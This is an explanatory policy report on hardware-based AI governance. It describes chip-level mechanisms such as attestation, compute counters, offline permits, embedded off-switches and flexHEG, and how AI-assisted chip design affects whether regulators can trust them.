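# Hardware-based AI governance when AI systems design the chips

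## How an AI chip is designed and where oversight could be built in

Hardware-based AI governance is the oversight of artificial intelligence through the chips that run it. Its main tool is the hardware-enabled mechanism, a feature built into a chip or its low-level software that reports on or restricts the chip's use. One mechanism might let an exporter check which country a chip is in, and another might disable the chip when a permit expires. Similar features are already in use. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the examples of iPhones, which use one to block unauthorised applications, and Google's data centres, which use one to check remotely that nobody has compromised the company's chips.

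Governments and chip firms have begun to seek oversight of AI chips. To combat smuggling, Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, said on 30 November 2026 that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). A bill before the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for the exported chips the bill covers. The definition is loose. In the March 2026 committee text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), it includes software, firmware and hardware features, as well as periodic visits by auditors. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by 4 December the last lawmaker with a say had agreed to attach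 the bill to the annual defence package, which Congress had yet to pass.

Suppose a regulator relies on a circuit that counts the operations a chip performs and halts the chip at a limit. The regulator can read the circuit's specification and buy the finished chip. But engineers and their software take many steps to turn one into the other, and AI now does some of that work. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists a product from Synopsys, a vendor of chip-design software, that writes circuit code from a plain-language description. If AI wrote the counter or arranged the silicon around it, the regulator needs a reason to believe the count.

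### Why governments look to chips

Data, algorithms and trained AI models can be copied at almost no cost, but chips cannot. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for governing AI through chips on four properties. Large-scale AI is detectable, because it often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. Chips are excludable, meaning that a seller or a government can keep someone from getting them. Computing power is quantifiable, because one can count the chips and the operations they perform. Finally, few firms make the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) names Nvidia for design, the Taiwanese company TSMC for manufacture, and the Dutch company ASML among the makers of the factory equipment.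 As of 2023, high-end AI chips also made up fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips produced worldwide, so rules for them need hardly affect the rest of the electronics industry.

All this helps a regulator mostly up to the point of sale. Exporters check a buyer's name against an official blacklist, but a smuggler can set up a shell company in days for a few thousand dollars, and investigators may need years to get that company onto the list. CNAS describes a smuggler who ordered 2,400 AI chips through a shell company in Malaysia, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, attributes the interest in checking where chips are to large-scale smuggling.

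The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on the makers of models that took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that developers report these operation counts themselves. The EU, the United States and Britain have no independent technical means of checking them. A chip that counted its own operations and cryptographically signed the total would provide a way to do so.

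Proponents of such rules concede that they have limits. Sastry and colleagues note that a specialised military system may need too little computing power to be covered. The Clipper chip is also a discouraging precedent. The US National Security Agency developed it in the 1990s for telecommunications equipment, with a back door that let officials listen to calls. Privacy objections and technical weaknesses kept it from being widely adopted, and O'Gara and colleagues expect any proposal that sounds similar to meet the same suspicion.

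### What a mechanism is made of

Most mechanisms use the same few parts. The root of trust is the small part of a chip that holds its secret key, and the chip's other security features depend on it. Firmware is the low-level software that runs on the chip, and the manufacturer can usually update it after sale. Attestation is a signed statement by the chip about its identity or the software it runs. When the chip starts, it computes a short fingerprint of its firmware and signs the fingerprint with the secret key. Changing even one character of the firmware changes the fingerprint. An outsider can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compare the fingerprint with the published one for the approved version.

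Commercial AI chips already do much of this. Nvidia has authenticated the firmware on its data-centre chips since the V100, and it added an on-chip root of trust and attested start-up with the Hopper generation, which includes the widely used H100. CNAS cautions that the designers of such commercial features did not usually plan for a well-funded attacker with the chip in a laboratory.

Attestation has another limit, which matters more once AI has helped design the circuits. The fingerprint covers the firmware but does not show whether the counter underneath counts correctly, so a chip with a faulty counter would put a valid signature on a false total. O'Gara and colleagues observe that, in general, a trustworthy security module cannot correct a corrupted input. The regulator therefore has to consider how the circuit was produced as well as what the chip reports.

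### From specification to working chip

Architects at the design firm first set out what the chip must do in text documents, slides and notes, as *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (2026) describes, and then divide it into modules. At this stage, someone also decides which operations the regulator's counter includes, who may reset the total, and whether the total survives a loss of power. An omission or bad decision here will pass most later checks, because they compare the design with its specification or with an earlier version of itself.

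Hardware engineers turn the specification into register-transfer level (RTL) code, text that describes what the circuits do. This is the last form of the design that a person can read easily. *VeriLoC* (2025) notes that firms save time at this stage by using ready-made modules from other companies, so the counter may sit beside code written elsewhere. Verification engineers then simulate the design and often load it onto a reprogrammable chip to test it with real software. Pezzarossa, Schoeberl and colleagues took student designs through the whole process at European universities and found that a module passing simulation on its own did not guarantee a working chip (*Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education*, 2026).

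Engineers then give the RTL code to synthesis software, along with constraints such as the speed the chip must reach. *AutoEDA* (2025) explains that the software converts the code into an intermediate form, reworks it to shorten delays, and maps the result onto a library of standard cells, the small stock circuits that the factory can build. This produces the netlist, a list of gates and connections. The counter is now hard to find. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and one proposal that Ansari discusses would add security blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each. Equivalence checking, a proof by computer that two descriptions of a circuit behave the same, protects the design at this point. Liu and colleagues describe a physical-design stage that rejects an optimised netlist if it fails this check.

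Physical-design engineers next give the netlist a shape, again with software that does most of the arranging:

- Floorplanning settles where the macros and other blocks sit. Macros are large ready-made blocks such as memories. *Trinity* (2026) puts the number of movable blocks at tens to a few hundred.
- Power planning lays out the grid that feeds the circuits.
- Placement finds a legal position for every standard cell, between 100,000 and 10 million of them by the same paper's figures.
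- Clock tree synthesis builds the network that keeps the circuits in step.
- Routing draws the wires on the chip's metal layers.

These steps are not meant to change the chip's function, but they determine whether signals arrive in time. *OpenLayout* (2026) stresses that a poor floorplan constrains every later step. According to *Reasoning Across Scales* (2026), a late optimisation may also force a team to reopen earlier decisions. This complicates outside review, because the RTL code a reviewer approved may no longer be the code behind the final layout.

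Routing produces a layout file, usually in GDSII format, which holds the geometric shapes that the factory will make. Before the file leaves the firm, engineers run final checks, known as sign-off. Design-rule checking tests whether the factory can make the shapes, layout-versus-schematic checking tests whether they match the netlist, and timing analysis tests whether the circuit is fast enough. Sign-off may include another round of equivalence checking. The finished design then goes to the factory, a step called tape-out. Twenty students at the Technical University of Denmark reached tape-out in a single course. Their 10-square-millimetre chip, with two main subsystems and 11 memories, passed its design-rule, layout and timing checks and went to fabrication in May 2026. An AI chip goes through the same kinds of check on a much larger scale. A clean result means that the factory can build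 the design and that the layout matches the netlist. An unwanted function in the RTL code would also pass, because every later description of the design would match it.

The factory, or foundry, turns the design file into patterned silicon wafers. According to the engineering site All About Circuits, foundry engineers sometimes find problems that the design team has to correct, and tests on a small first batch can lead to a redesign. The next step is packaging, which for AI chips means mounting the processor and its memory on a shared base. The result is the part that a data centre buys. Engineers then check its power, clock and reset before they try any software on it.

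A mechanism that signs its reports needs a key, which the chip gets in a final step that appears in no design file. According to *Nvidia Hopper H100*, a page by the security-software firm Edgeless Systems, the manufacturer burns a unique private key into each H100's fuses during production, and Nvidia certifies the matching public key. O'Gara and colleagues consider it safest for the chip to generate its own key. Creating the key outside the chip, copying it in and deleting the original is less secure, because the regulator must trust that the original was deleted. Firmware is also installed at this step, and it will change again over the chip's life.

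How soon oversight could be added depends on where it is built in. A counting circuit has to be in the RTL code, so a regulator who wants one must wait for a new chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that wait at two years or more, including time to test the chip and convince the other parties that nobody planted a back door. A separate device mounted beside the chip could come sooner, taking perhaps one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and fit to existing chips. Firmware is the quickest to change, but it can use only the circuits already on the chip. The performance counters on current AI chips are designed for debugging, and the user can reset them.

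### Three ways for oversight to fail

Oversight through chips can fail because the mechanism does not do what its designers specified, because the chips that matter lack it, or because a design that was sound when made no longer is. These causes are worth separating because evidence about one seldom helps with another. For example, a proof that a chip's netlist matches its RTL code is not evidence that a rival firm's chips include the mechanism.

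A mechanism may depart from its specification accidentally or deliberately. An engineer might misread a sentence about resets, a module from another company might behave unexpectedly when combined with others, or someone with access might add a hidden change, known as a hardware Trojan. AI tools can now produce some of this work. Liu and colleagues warn that the output of language models may be wrong or incomplete, so whoever receives a file must decide whether to accept it, as was already good practice with files written by people. The worry is that AI can produce circuit code faster than people can read it, which makes designers rely more on automatic checks that are only as good as the specification behind them.

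Gaps in coverage depend mostly on how long mechanisms take to deploy and on who makes the chips. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for feasibility and found that the ones an international treaty would need most, such as on-chip counting, are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip counting would take 18 months to four years to develop, with four more years before enough chips carry it. A leading firm that began in December 2026 would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives only a minimum of "over a year" for new chips to replace the old stock. Meanwhile, the approach is workable because there are few suppliers, and their number may grow. O'Gara and colleagues note that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have their own chip-design projects, and if AI makes design cheaper, firms that no regulator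 has dealt with could join them.

A mechanism becomes easier to attack as it ages, even when every chip has it and every circuit is correct. Electron microscopes that can image a chip's structure and focused ion beams that can alter it are getting cheaper, and the longer a generation of chips stays in service, the longer attackers have to study it. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI chip has a working life of around three years, which they think reduces the risk somewhat, provided that each new generation repairs the flaws of the last. A mechanism can also become less useful while it still works exactly as specified. Developers may change how they train AI systems, and regulators would then learn little from a counter that once measured the right thing, even if its count were still accurate.

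## Choosing what the chip must report or enforce

Somebody has to decide what a mechanism is for before anyone can judge whether it works. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) distinguishes verification, in which a chip's user proves a claim about the chip's work, from operating licences, which can block a chip whose owner acquired it in breach of export rules. Verification leaves people to decide what to do about a breach, while a licence takes effect even where no inspector can go. Licences therefore suit smuggled chips better, but a faulty one could shut down a law-abiding company's data centre.

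The choice also depends on the likely attacker. CNAS distinguishes three kinds: those who spend little and badly want to avoid discovery, those who spend a lot but still want to avoid it, and those who spend a lot and do not care about being discovered. A counter that is adequate for a cloud company reporting to its own government may be useless against a state that has the chip in a laboratory.

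### Signed reports

Attestation is the least intrusive option, and several other mechanisms build on it. The chip signs measurements of itself, such as the fingerprint of its firmware, and a regulator or auditor checks the signature. O'Gara and colleagues add that the regulator or auditor should receive the chip's public key, which is needed for this check, before the chip takes any measurements. They also say the chip should ideally take the measurements inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a walled-off part of a processor that protects code and data even from the machine's owner.

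A chip can easily report its firmware version, but a regulator might also want to know whether the chip was training an AI model, whether the developer used a prohibited dataset, or whether a safety test took place. Ansari cites an assessment by Heim and colleagues that nobody can yet verify such details without looking at the customer's code or data. Methods for recognising the type of work are more advanced. Classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, using data such as power draw and network traffic. Those tests assumed cooperative users, and nobody has systematically measured the accuracy when users disguise their work.

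Scale is another obstacle, because a leading developer may train a model on more than 100,000 chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) said that the secure modes of AI chips did not yet support work spread over several chips, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

Attestation requires little new hardware, because the H100 already has most of the parts. It protects well against altered firmware but much less well against attacks on the circuits. Ansari points to Intel's SGX, a TEE for ordinary processors in which researchers repeatedly found serious weaknesses. A TEE's cryptographic circuits also cannot change after manufacture, so if an algorithm becomes unsafe, the owner has to replace the hardware.

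### Counting computation

A regulator who wants a total must choose what to count. O'Gara and colleagues adapt a list of candidates from *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a 2024 working paper by Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation. Uses of the floating-point circuits, which do arithmetic with fractions, indicate high-accuracy matrix multiplication, the bulk of the work in AI. Uses of the integer circuits indicate a faster kind of matrix multiplication. Traffic between chips suggests that many chips are working on one model, and energy or clock cycles show how heavily someone is using the hardware.

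Every candidate measure of chip use leaves something out. A counter on the floating-point circuits alone would miss integer operations. Clock cycles, the ticks that keep a chip's circuits in step, cover all kinds of work but do not distinguish training a model from running one. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, still prefers them because they come closest to measuring time in use, every AI chip can track them, and a chip probably has several clocks whose readings it can compare to detect tampering.

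The cheapest meter uses counters already on the chip. Ansari, citing the RAND paper, reports that the H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic between chips. Engineers could add logic that compares a counter with a permitted maximum. Ansari considers this the weakest design against a determined attacker because users can reset these debugging counters. It could still serve a domestic regulator dealing with cooperative cloud companies. Stronger meters need new circuits, either spread across the chip or gathered in a separate processor, and Ansari found no working prototype of either in the literature.

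Even a perfect meter measures only its own chip. A developer who trained a model on 10,000 chips could submit accurate, signed totals from only 6,000 of them. To add up the computation behind one model, the regulator also has to know which chips trained it.

### Limiting how many chips work together

Training a leading AI model requires chips to exchange data very quickly, so a regulator could also observe or restrict that exchange. The RAND paper proposed a "fixed set", a group of chips that the manufacturer assembles so that they can communicate at full speed with each other but only slowly with anything outside. One version, from a US Commerce Department request for comment, would keep outside traffic below one gigabyte per second. O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap on the number of neighbours a chip may have. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks its neighbours'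 identities before exchanging data, and a regulator can raise or lower the cap.

Encryption could enforce such a cap. If every chip encrypted its outgoing data, whoever issued the decryption keys would decide which chips could work together. The H100 has circuits that encrypt its traffic with the server's main processor, and O'Gara and colleagues think it would need more of them for the faster links between AI chips. Chip firms have their own reason to add these circuits, since encrypted links would also protect customers' models from theft.

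Permanent groups of chips are hard to maintain, because chips in large clusters fail regularly and somebody has to replace them without breaking the seal on the group. Nobody has worked out what limit on link speed would prevent the training of leading models without hindering scientific computing. The bigger doubt is whether training will continue to need fast links. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) over ordinary internet connections between continents. Those models are far smaller than the leading ones, but a limit that takes years to deploy has to suit the training methods in use when it takes effect.

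### One permit from issue to expiry

Under offline licensing, a chip runs only if it has a valid permit, which is a small signed file. Because this condition applies to each chip separately, the regulator doesn't need to determine which chips are working together. The chip needs no connection to the regulator while it runs. Petrie's 2024 design could be installed on existing chips through a firmware update, and its example permit allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles.

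1. The owner sends the chip's identification number to the regulator. An email would do, so the scheme also works for chips that have no internet connection.
2. The regulator decides whether the owner may use the chip. If so, it writes a file containing the chip's number, the permit number 12 and the allowance of 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, and signs the file with its private key.
3. The owner loads the file. The chip's firmware checks that the file names this chip, that 12 is higher than the last permit number used, that the allowance is a sensible figure, and that the signature fits the regulator's public key, which is stored in the firmware.
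4. The chip permanently records permit 12 as used and only then adds 10<sup>15</sup> to its meter.
5. The meter falls as clock cycles pass.
6. At zero the chip halts and looks for permit 13. If it finds none, it sends an error message and does no further computation.

Petrie gives no clock speed, but at an assumed 1.5 billion cycles per second, the permit lasts 10<sup>15</sup> ÷ (1.5 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 667,000 seconds, or about 7.7 days. If the chip can perform at most 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations per second, a round figure for a chip of the H100's class, one permit covers at most 6.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would take at least 15,000 permits, which is 15 for each of 1,000 chips running at full speed for almost four months. A regulator could therefore cap a developer's training compute without learning anything about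 the model, provided that the developer had no unlicensed chips.

The example also shows some practical difficulties. A data centre with 100,000 chips would need about 13,000 permits a day. If someone switches a chip off on the second day, the rest of its permit is lost, because the chip has already recorded the permit as used. The chip may also run out of space to record permits. Petrie suggests keeping the record in fuses that a chip can blow but never restore, and thinks that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each permit uses one fuse and 100 are free, permits of 7.7 days will last about 770 days, well short of the five years of use that Petrie assumes in calculations for a later design. The regulator could issue larger permits, but then a smuggled chip with one in storage would run for longer.

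Petrie designed the checks in step 3 to stop cheap, large-scale evasion. They stop an owner from forging a permit, using one twice or sharing it between chips. The scheme needs firmware that the chip verifies at start-up, protection against reinstalling an older version, and memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Nvidia's product description implies that the H100 has all three. The design does not withstand physical attacks, but Petrie expects these to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

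The regulator's and manufacturer's private keys, which are outside the chip, matter just as much. Anyone who obtained the regulator's key could issue permits, and anyone with the manufacturer's could sign firmware that ignores permits. Petrie proposes that several regulators sign each permit, so that one stolen key would not be enough to issue one. Petrie also proposes that chip manufacturers not decide who gets a permit, since refusing a customer is bad publicity for them.

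A chip whose permit has expired need not switch off completely. In RAND's version, it falls back to 1% of its performance. The RAND paper compared this to Intel On Demand, which made customers pay to unlock features already in their server processors. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* notes that Intel's "Granite Rapids" processors no longer include the scheme. Customers had complained about paying twice for the same circuits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial software defined silicon initiative*. Intel On Demand showed that a firm can sell chips with locks in them, but it gives less reason to expect that buyers will accept such locks voluntarily. CNAS accordingly recommends that the US government reward chip firms with easier access to export markets.

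### Thousands of small off-switches

The firmware design has a few critical parts, and an attacker who defeats one of them may defeat the whole scheme. To address this weakness, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the lock across thousands of small "security blocks" on each chip. Each block would control a simple operation that the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data left or right. If even a few parts of an AI chip produce wrong results, the whole computation is useless, so someone who wanted to use an unlicensed chip would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them.

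When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero. Each block generates a nonce, a random number for one-time use, and the owner passes it to the authority that grants permission. The authority signs a permit valid only for that nonce. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which then drops by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops working. An old permit will not work again because it is valid only for an old nonce. With 128-bit nonces, repeats are unlikely enough to ignore. If a million chips with 10,000 blocks each used two permits per block every day for five years, the chance that a new nonce would match an earlier one would be about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>.

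The blocks hold no secret that an attacker could extract, because they need only the authority's public key, which is part of the circuit. Petrie wants the design to withstand a secret project with a billion-dollar budget and considerable expertise that tries to unlock more than 10,000 chips. Withstanding a state that attacks openly is a longer-term goal.

The design would use a small share of the chip's transistors. The signature check takes about 9,000 logic gates, which brings a block to roughly 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of those in an H100. Ansari thinks this transistor allowance is tight, because bank cards and payment terminals use considerable extra circuitry to resist electrical interference and eavesdropping. The objection seems manageable, since the total would be 1.5% even if every block tripled in size.

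Other drawbacks are harder to estimate. Petrie acknowledges that thousands of extra blocks could complicate the physical design and that a flaw in them could block legitimate use. The nonces also have to leave the data centre, which may worry operators who allow no outgoing connection. Petrie estimates that they amount to around 10 kilobytes, which fits roughly a thousand blocks, but ten thousand blocks would send 160 kilobytes.

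Redundancy protects less well against design errors than against physical attacks, which is particularly relevant when AI writes the circuit code. An attacker would have to repeat a physical attack on thousands of blocks, but if the blocks are copies of one piece of RTL code, an error in that code is in all of them. For example, if the error stopped a block from reducing its allowance under some rare condition, every block would fail in the same way under that condition. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs with different weaknesses. Some blocks would use a stored counter in place of random numbers, some would use a different kind of cryptography, and some would use a long list of secret digits with no cryptography. This helps less if one AI tool writes every version and makes the same mistake in each.

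### flexHEG: a second processor in a sealed box

Each mechanism described so far does one job. Somebody must choose that job before the chip goes into production or, for a firmware scheme, within the limits of existing circuits. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, postpones the choice. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) set two requirements: there should be no technically viable way to bypass the check and keep the chip usable, even through sophisticated physical tampering, and policymakers should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

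Petrie and colleagues would meet these requirements with two components. The first, the guarantee processor, is programmable, and all traffic to and from the AI chip passes through it. It can read this traffic and some of the AI chip's internal state, and it can encrypt and sign outgoing data. The second is a secure enclosure around the guarantee processor, the AI chip and their memory. If someone tries to open or pierce the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secret keys, so the device can no longer sign anything. The same circuit could also destroy the AI chip by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses. It has no connection to the guarantee processor, so nobody can set it off remotely.

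Suppose a developer wants to show that it trained a model with fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Each guarantee processor records the work of its own AI chip. The processors authenticate one another, combine their records without counting the same work twice, and sign a single statement that the total was below the limit. The regulator does not learn the exact total or anything about the model's design. A companion volume, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), works through an example of counting operations across several chips.

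The owner of a flexHEG device could use it only to prove such claims, or its firmware could enforce rules, such as requiring a safety test in any training above a certain size. The device might require a firmware update every three months or so and block the AI chip without one. This keeps security fixes and rules current, but it also lets whoever signs the updates disable the chip within about three months by withholding the next one. Several governments could share that power.

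flexHEG is the most capable of these proposals and the furthest from a product. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, while expecting early ones to compromise on security and on the complexity of the rules. AI chips produce a great deal of heat, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that cooling them inside a tamper-resistant enclosure may be difficult. Ansari adds that nobody has published the cost in speed of passing all of a chip's traffic through another processor, and that a single guarantee processor is a single point of failure.

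That concentration helps a checker who is worried about AI-designed circuits. Petrie and colleagues want everyone to be able to inspect the guarantee processor's design, and the processor would be far smaller than the AI chip, whose design would presumably stay secret. It could also do much of its counting from the traffic it monitors, so a faulty counter inside the AI chip would matter less. But it would still depend on circuits outside its control for the parts of the AI chip's internal state that it reads.

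*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, moves the checking further from the chip. It proposes narrow-purpose verification hardware for data centres, and a data centre, jointly verified by rival parties, that can run checks without exposing private data. According to the paper, this is possible within a few years, given a serious effort. Such a scheme would depend less on the AI chip working correctly, but it could not switch off a chip smuggled out of the building.

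### How ready the proposals are

In April 2026 Ansari graded 20 mechanisms for readiness by reviewing published literature. "Currently deployable" means that a production system or working prototype exists. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and there is no clear way to build the "speculative" ones. Some mechanisms have more than one rating because they come in easier and harder versions.

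| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud companies' billing records; recognising AI training with cooperative providers; coarse power monitoring; analysis of trade data; physical inspection; denial of cloud access; export controls on chips; restrictions on chipmaking equipment; legal duties to report large training runs |
| Near-term | Recognising AI training despite evasion; identity checks on cloud customers; power monitoring specific to AI; software-based location checks; a chip registry; attestation with existing commercial features; external limits on cluster size; full controls on chip production |
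| Requires R&D | On-chip counting of operations; tamper-resistant location checks; TEE reports on a chip's work; records that let a verifier recompute parts of a training run; flexHEG claims; attestation that can resist a state; off-switches; remote disablement; hardware-enforced licensing |
| Speculative | Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval; on-chip limits on networking; political acceptance of remote disablement |

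The mechanisms in the top row require no changes to a chip. Almost all of the mechanisms that need new circuits are in the bottom two rows. AI assistance in chip design therefore mostly affects mechanisms that nobody has built yet, so there is still time to decide how to check them.

Earlier work was more hopeful than Ansari, who rates one of RAND's two main 2024 proposals, offline licensing in hardware, as requiring R&D and the other, on-chip networking limits, as speculative. CNAS wrote in the same year that much of the necessary functionality was already in widespread use and that moderate effort could probably supply the rest. These assessments conflict less than they seem to, because CNAS was considering which parts existed, while Ansari was considering whether anyone had assembled them into something that could survive an attacker. CNAS also named physical security as the main technical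 challenge, and the RAND paper conceded that the H100's security features do not protect the chip's operation from physical attack.

O'Gara and colleagues based their report on an August 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They listed unsolved questions for each mechanism rather than grading it. They were most interested in what could be added to existing chips, because the stock of chips without mechanisms grows every month. By that standard, the firmware version of offline licensing, which Ansari's taxonomy doesn't list separately, looks better than the hardware versions.

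Researchers disagree about how much security is enough. The flexHEG memo requires that no workable bypass exist. Ansari considers this the wrong standard and would require only that evasion cost companies and criminal groups more than compliance does, and that a state that attacks its own chips leave evidence inspectors can find. Ansari's standard seems right for a treaty under which inspectors visit. It does not help with a smuggled chip in an unknown building, where nobody will look at the evidence, so an off-switch has to meet a stricter standard than a counter.

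The apparent agreement among proponents also deserves some caution, because the field is small. James Petrie wrote both licensing designs and co-wrote the flexHEG report and O'Gara and colleagues' report. Gabriel Kulp worked on O'Gara and colleagues' report and led the RAND paper, and Onni Aarne co-wrote the CNAS and flexHEG reports. Their estimates are informed but not independent of one another, and none is based on a finished chip.

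A published design would give outsiders more to examine. The Hardware AI Governance Lab, part of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, expects its first hardware governance design profile in late 2026 and plans to support proof-of-concept systems after that. Petrie is an affiliate of the lab.

### Which parts have to be right

The mechanisms differ in how much they depend on the chip design steps where AI could be used. Firmware licensing depends on them least, because it uses existing circuits and nearly all the new work is in code that the manufacturer can fix. On-chip metering depends heavily on logic design, because the counter has to cover every relevant circuit.

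Unusually, embedded off-switches also depend on the chip's layout. Petrie wants the security transistors right next to the circuits they control, so that any attempt to edit one risks damaging the other, and wants auditors to confirm that every data path passes through several blocks. A design tool that optimized the layout only for speed and size might place the security transistors away from those circuits, and the chip would still pass every functional test. The security of flexHEG depends mostly on one small processor and on the absence of any route around it.

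| Mechanism | Logic | Layout | Keys | Firmware | Outside servers and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed software report | Start-up check, fingerprint and signing circuits | Must not expose the private key | Chip's private key stays secret | Approved version has no serious flaws | Hold correct public keys and approved fingerprints |
| On-chip metering | Counter covers all relevant circuits and resists resets | Protects the wires that feed the counter | Chip's private key signs the total | Cannot alter the count | Know which chips took part |
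| Limit on linked chips | Identity check and encryption on every fast link | Leaves no unguarded link | Chip identities and the regulator's key | Applies the current limit | Authorise changes and replacements |
| Offline licensing by firmware | Existing clock counter and permanent memory | Existing layout, with little new to check | Regulator's permit key and manufacturer's firmware key | Checks permits, runs the meter and halts the chip | Issue permits on time and to the right owners |
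| Embedded off-switches | Nonce, signature check and allowance in every block | Blocks control every data path and sit beside the circuits they control | Authority's private key; its public key is fixed in the circuit | Only carries messages, so needs little trust | Answer nonces before allowances run out |
| flexHEG | Guarantee processor and tamper detection | No route around the guarantee processor; enclosure has no gaps | Device keys, erased after tampering | Applies the rules correctly and stays up to date | Write and sign updates |

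## Finding out which design steps AI carries out

Once a regulator has chosen a mechanism, it knows which circuits have to be right and can ask how the chip firm produced them. The answer "AI helped design the chip" is not much use, because it could refer to a chatbot that explains old documents, a program that searches for a smaller adder, or an agent (a language model that runs software tools and decides what to do next). Ghose, Kahng and Pramanik (2026) note in *Progress and Roadmap Toward an Automated EDA R&D Engineer* that specialists used to discuss whether models could answer questions about chip design, and now discuss whether agents can complete real design tasks.

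### From engineers' questions to layout

At Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026, chief scientist Bill Dally described how the company uses AI, in a conversation summarised in *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*. The most limited use is answering questions. Nvidia further trained open language models on its internal documents, including the design code of every graphics processing unit (GPU, the type of chip used for most AI work) it has made. The resulting models, ChipNeMo and BugNeMo, explain Nvidia's hardware to engineers, write short pieces of code and summarise bug reports. An engineer decides what to do with the output. If ChipNeMo gave a wrong answer about how a counter resets and an engineer acted on it, the error would enter the design under the engineer's name, and the code's history would not show that AI was involved.

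Commercial tools for writing RTL code now do much more than write short pieces of it. The start-up ChipAgents sells agents that read a customer's code, change it to fit a specification, run simulations and trace faults, according to *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), from the Chinese site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu). ChipAgents reports that more than 120 semiconductor companies have deployed its software, but some of them may not yet have put any agent-written code into a product. In a typical trial of such tools, fewer than ten people share four or five licences for a year or more before their employer decides whether to expand, and companies usually begin with small modules or old designs.

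ChipAgents estimates that engineers spend about 60% of their time on testing and 25% on writing code. Dally's team is still working on ways to shorten testing with AI, but at the Design Automation Conference (DAC) in July 2026, Synopsys introduced a "fully autonomous" workflow, developed with Microsoft, that investigates why tests fail (Synopsys, 2026). Burke (2026), in *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC*, reports that Cadence and Siemens, the two other leading vendors of design software, announced long-running agents at the same conference.

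Synopsys followed in September with AgentEngineer, a family of agents for verification, layout, analog design, manufacturing and simulation, and Autopilot, the platform that coordinates them. The company's release, reprinted by Design & Reuse as *Synopsys Powers Autonomous Engineering with a Broad Portfolio of Long-Horizon Agents*, reports that teams reach "verification closure", the point at which they decide they have tested enough, up to 50 times faster. It also reports 20% higher coverage, meaning that the tests exercise more of the situations on the team's list. Neither figure shows whether fewer errors reach the factory, which a regulator would want to know, and a counter could still fail in a situation that nobody put on the list. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) says the products will be generally available at the end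 of 2026, so the finished versions can have contributed little to chips already on sale, although early customers may have used trial versions.

Nvidia designs arithmetic circuits with PrefixRL, a system that uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and learns from rewards. PrefixRL earns a reward when a circuit is fast enough, and the reward favours designs that use little area and power. Dally called the results "bizarre" and put them at 20% to 30% better than human designs. A 64-bit adder, a circuit that sums two binary numbers, took up 25% less area than the version from standard design software. A regulator's operation counter is a circuit of this general kind, so a tool like PrefixRL could well shape part of it. That alone should cause little concern, because equivalence checking can prove that a strange adder gives the same sums as a simple one, even if nobody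 understands why it works.

AI has taken over even more of the work of adapting cell libraries. Whenever Nvidia adopts a new manufacturing process, it has to redraw 2,500 to 3,000 standard cells. This used to occupy eight engineers for about ten months, or 80 person-months. A system called NVCell now does it overnight on one GPU:

1. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidates, proposes layouts for a cell.
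2. A conventional rule checker marks every violation, such as two wires that are too close together.
3. A reinforcement-learning agent changes the layout to remove the violations. It receives a reward for each one it clears and a small penalty for each step, so it learns to use few steps.

Nvidia says the cells match or beat human designs on area, power and speed. Engineers now contribute mostly by setting the rules and choosing what the system optimises.

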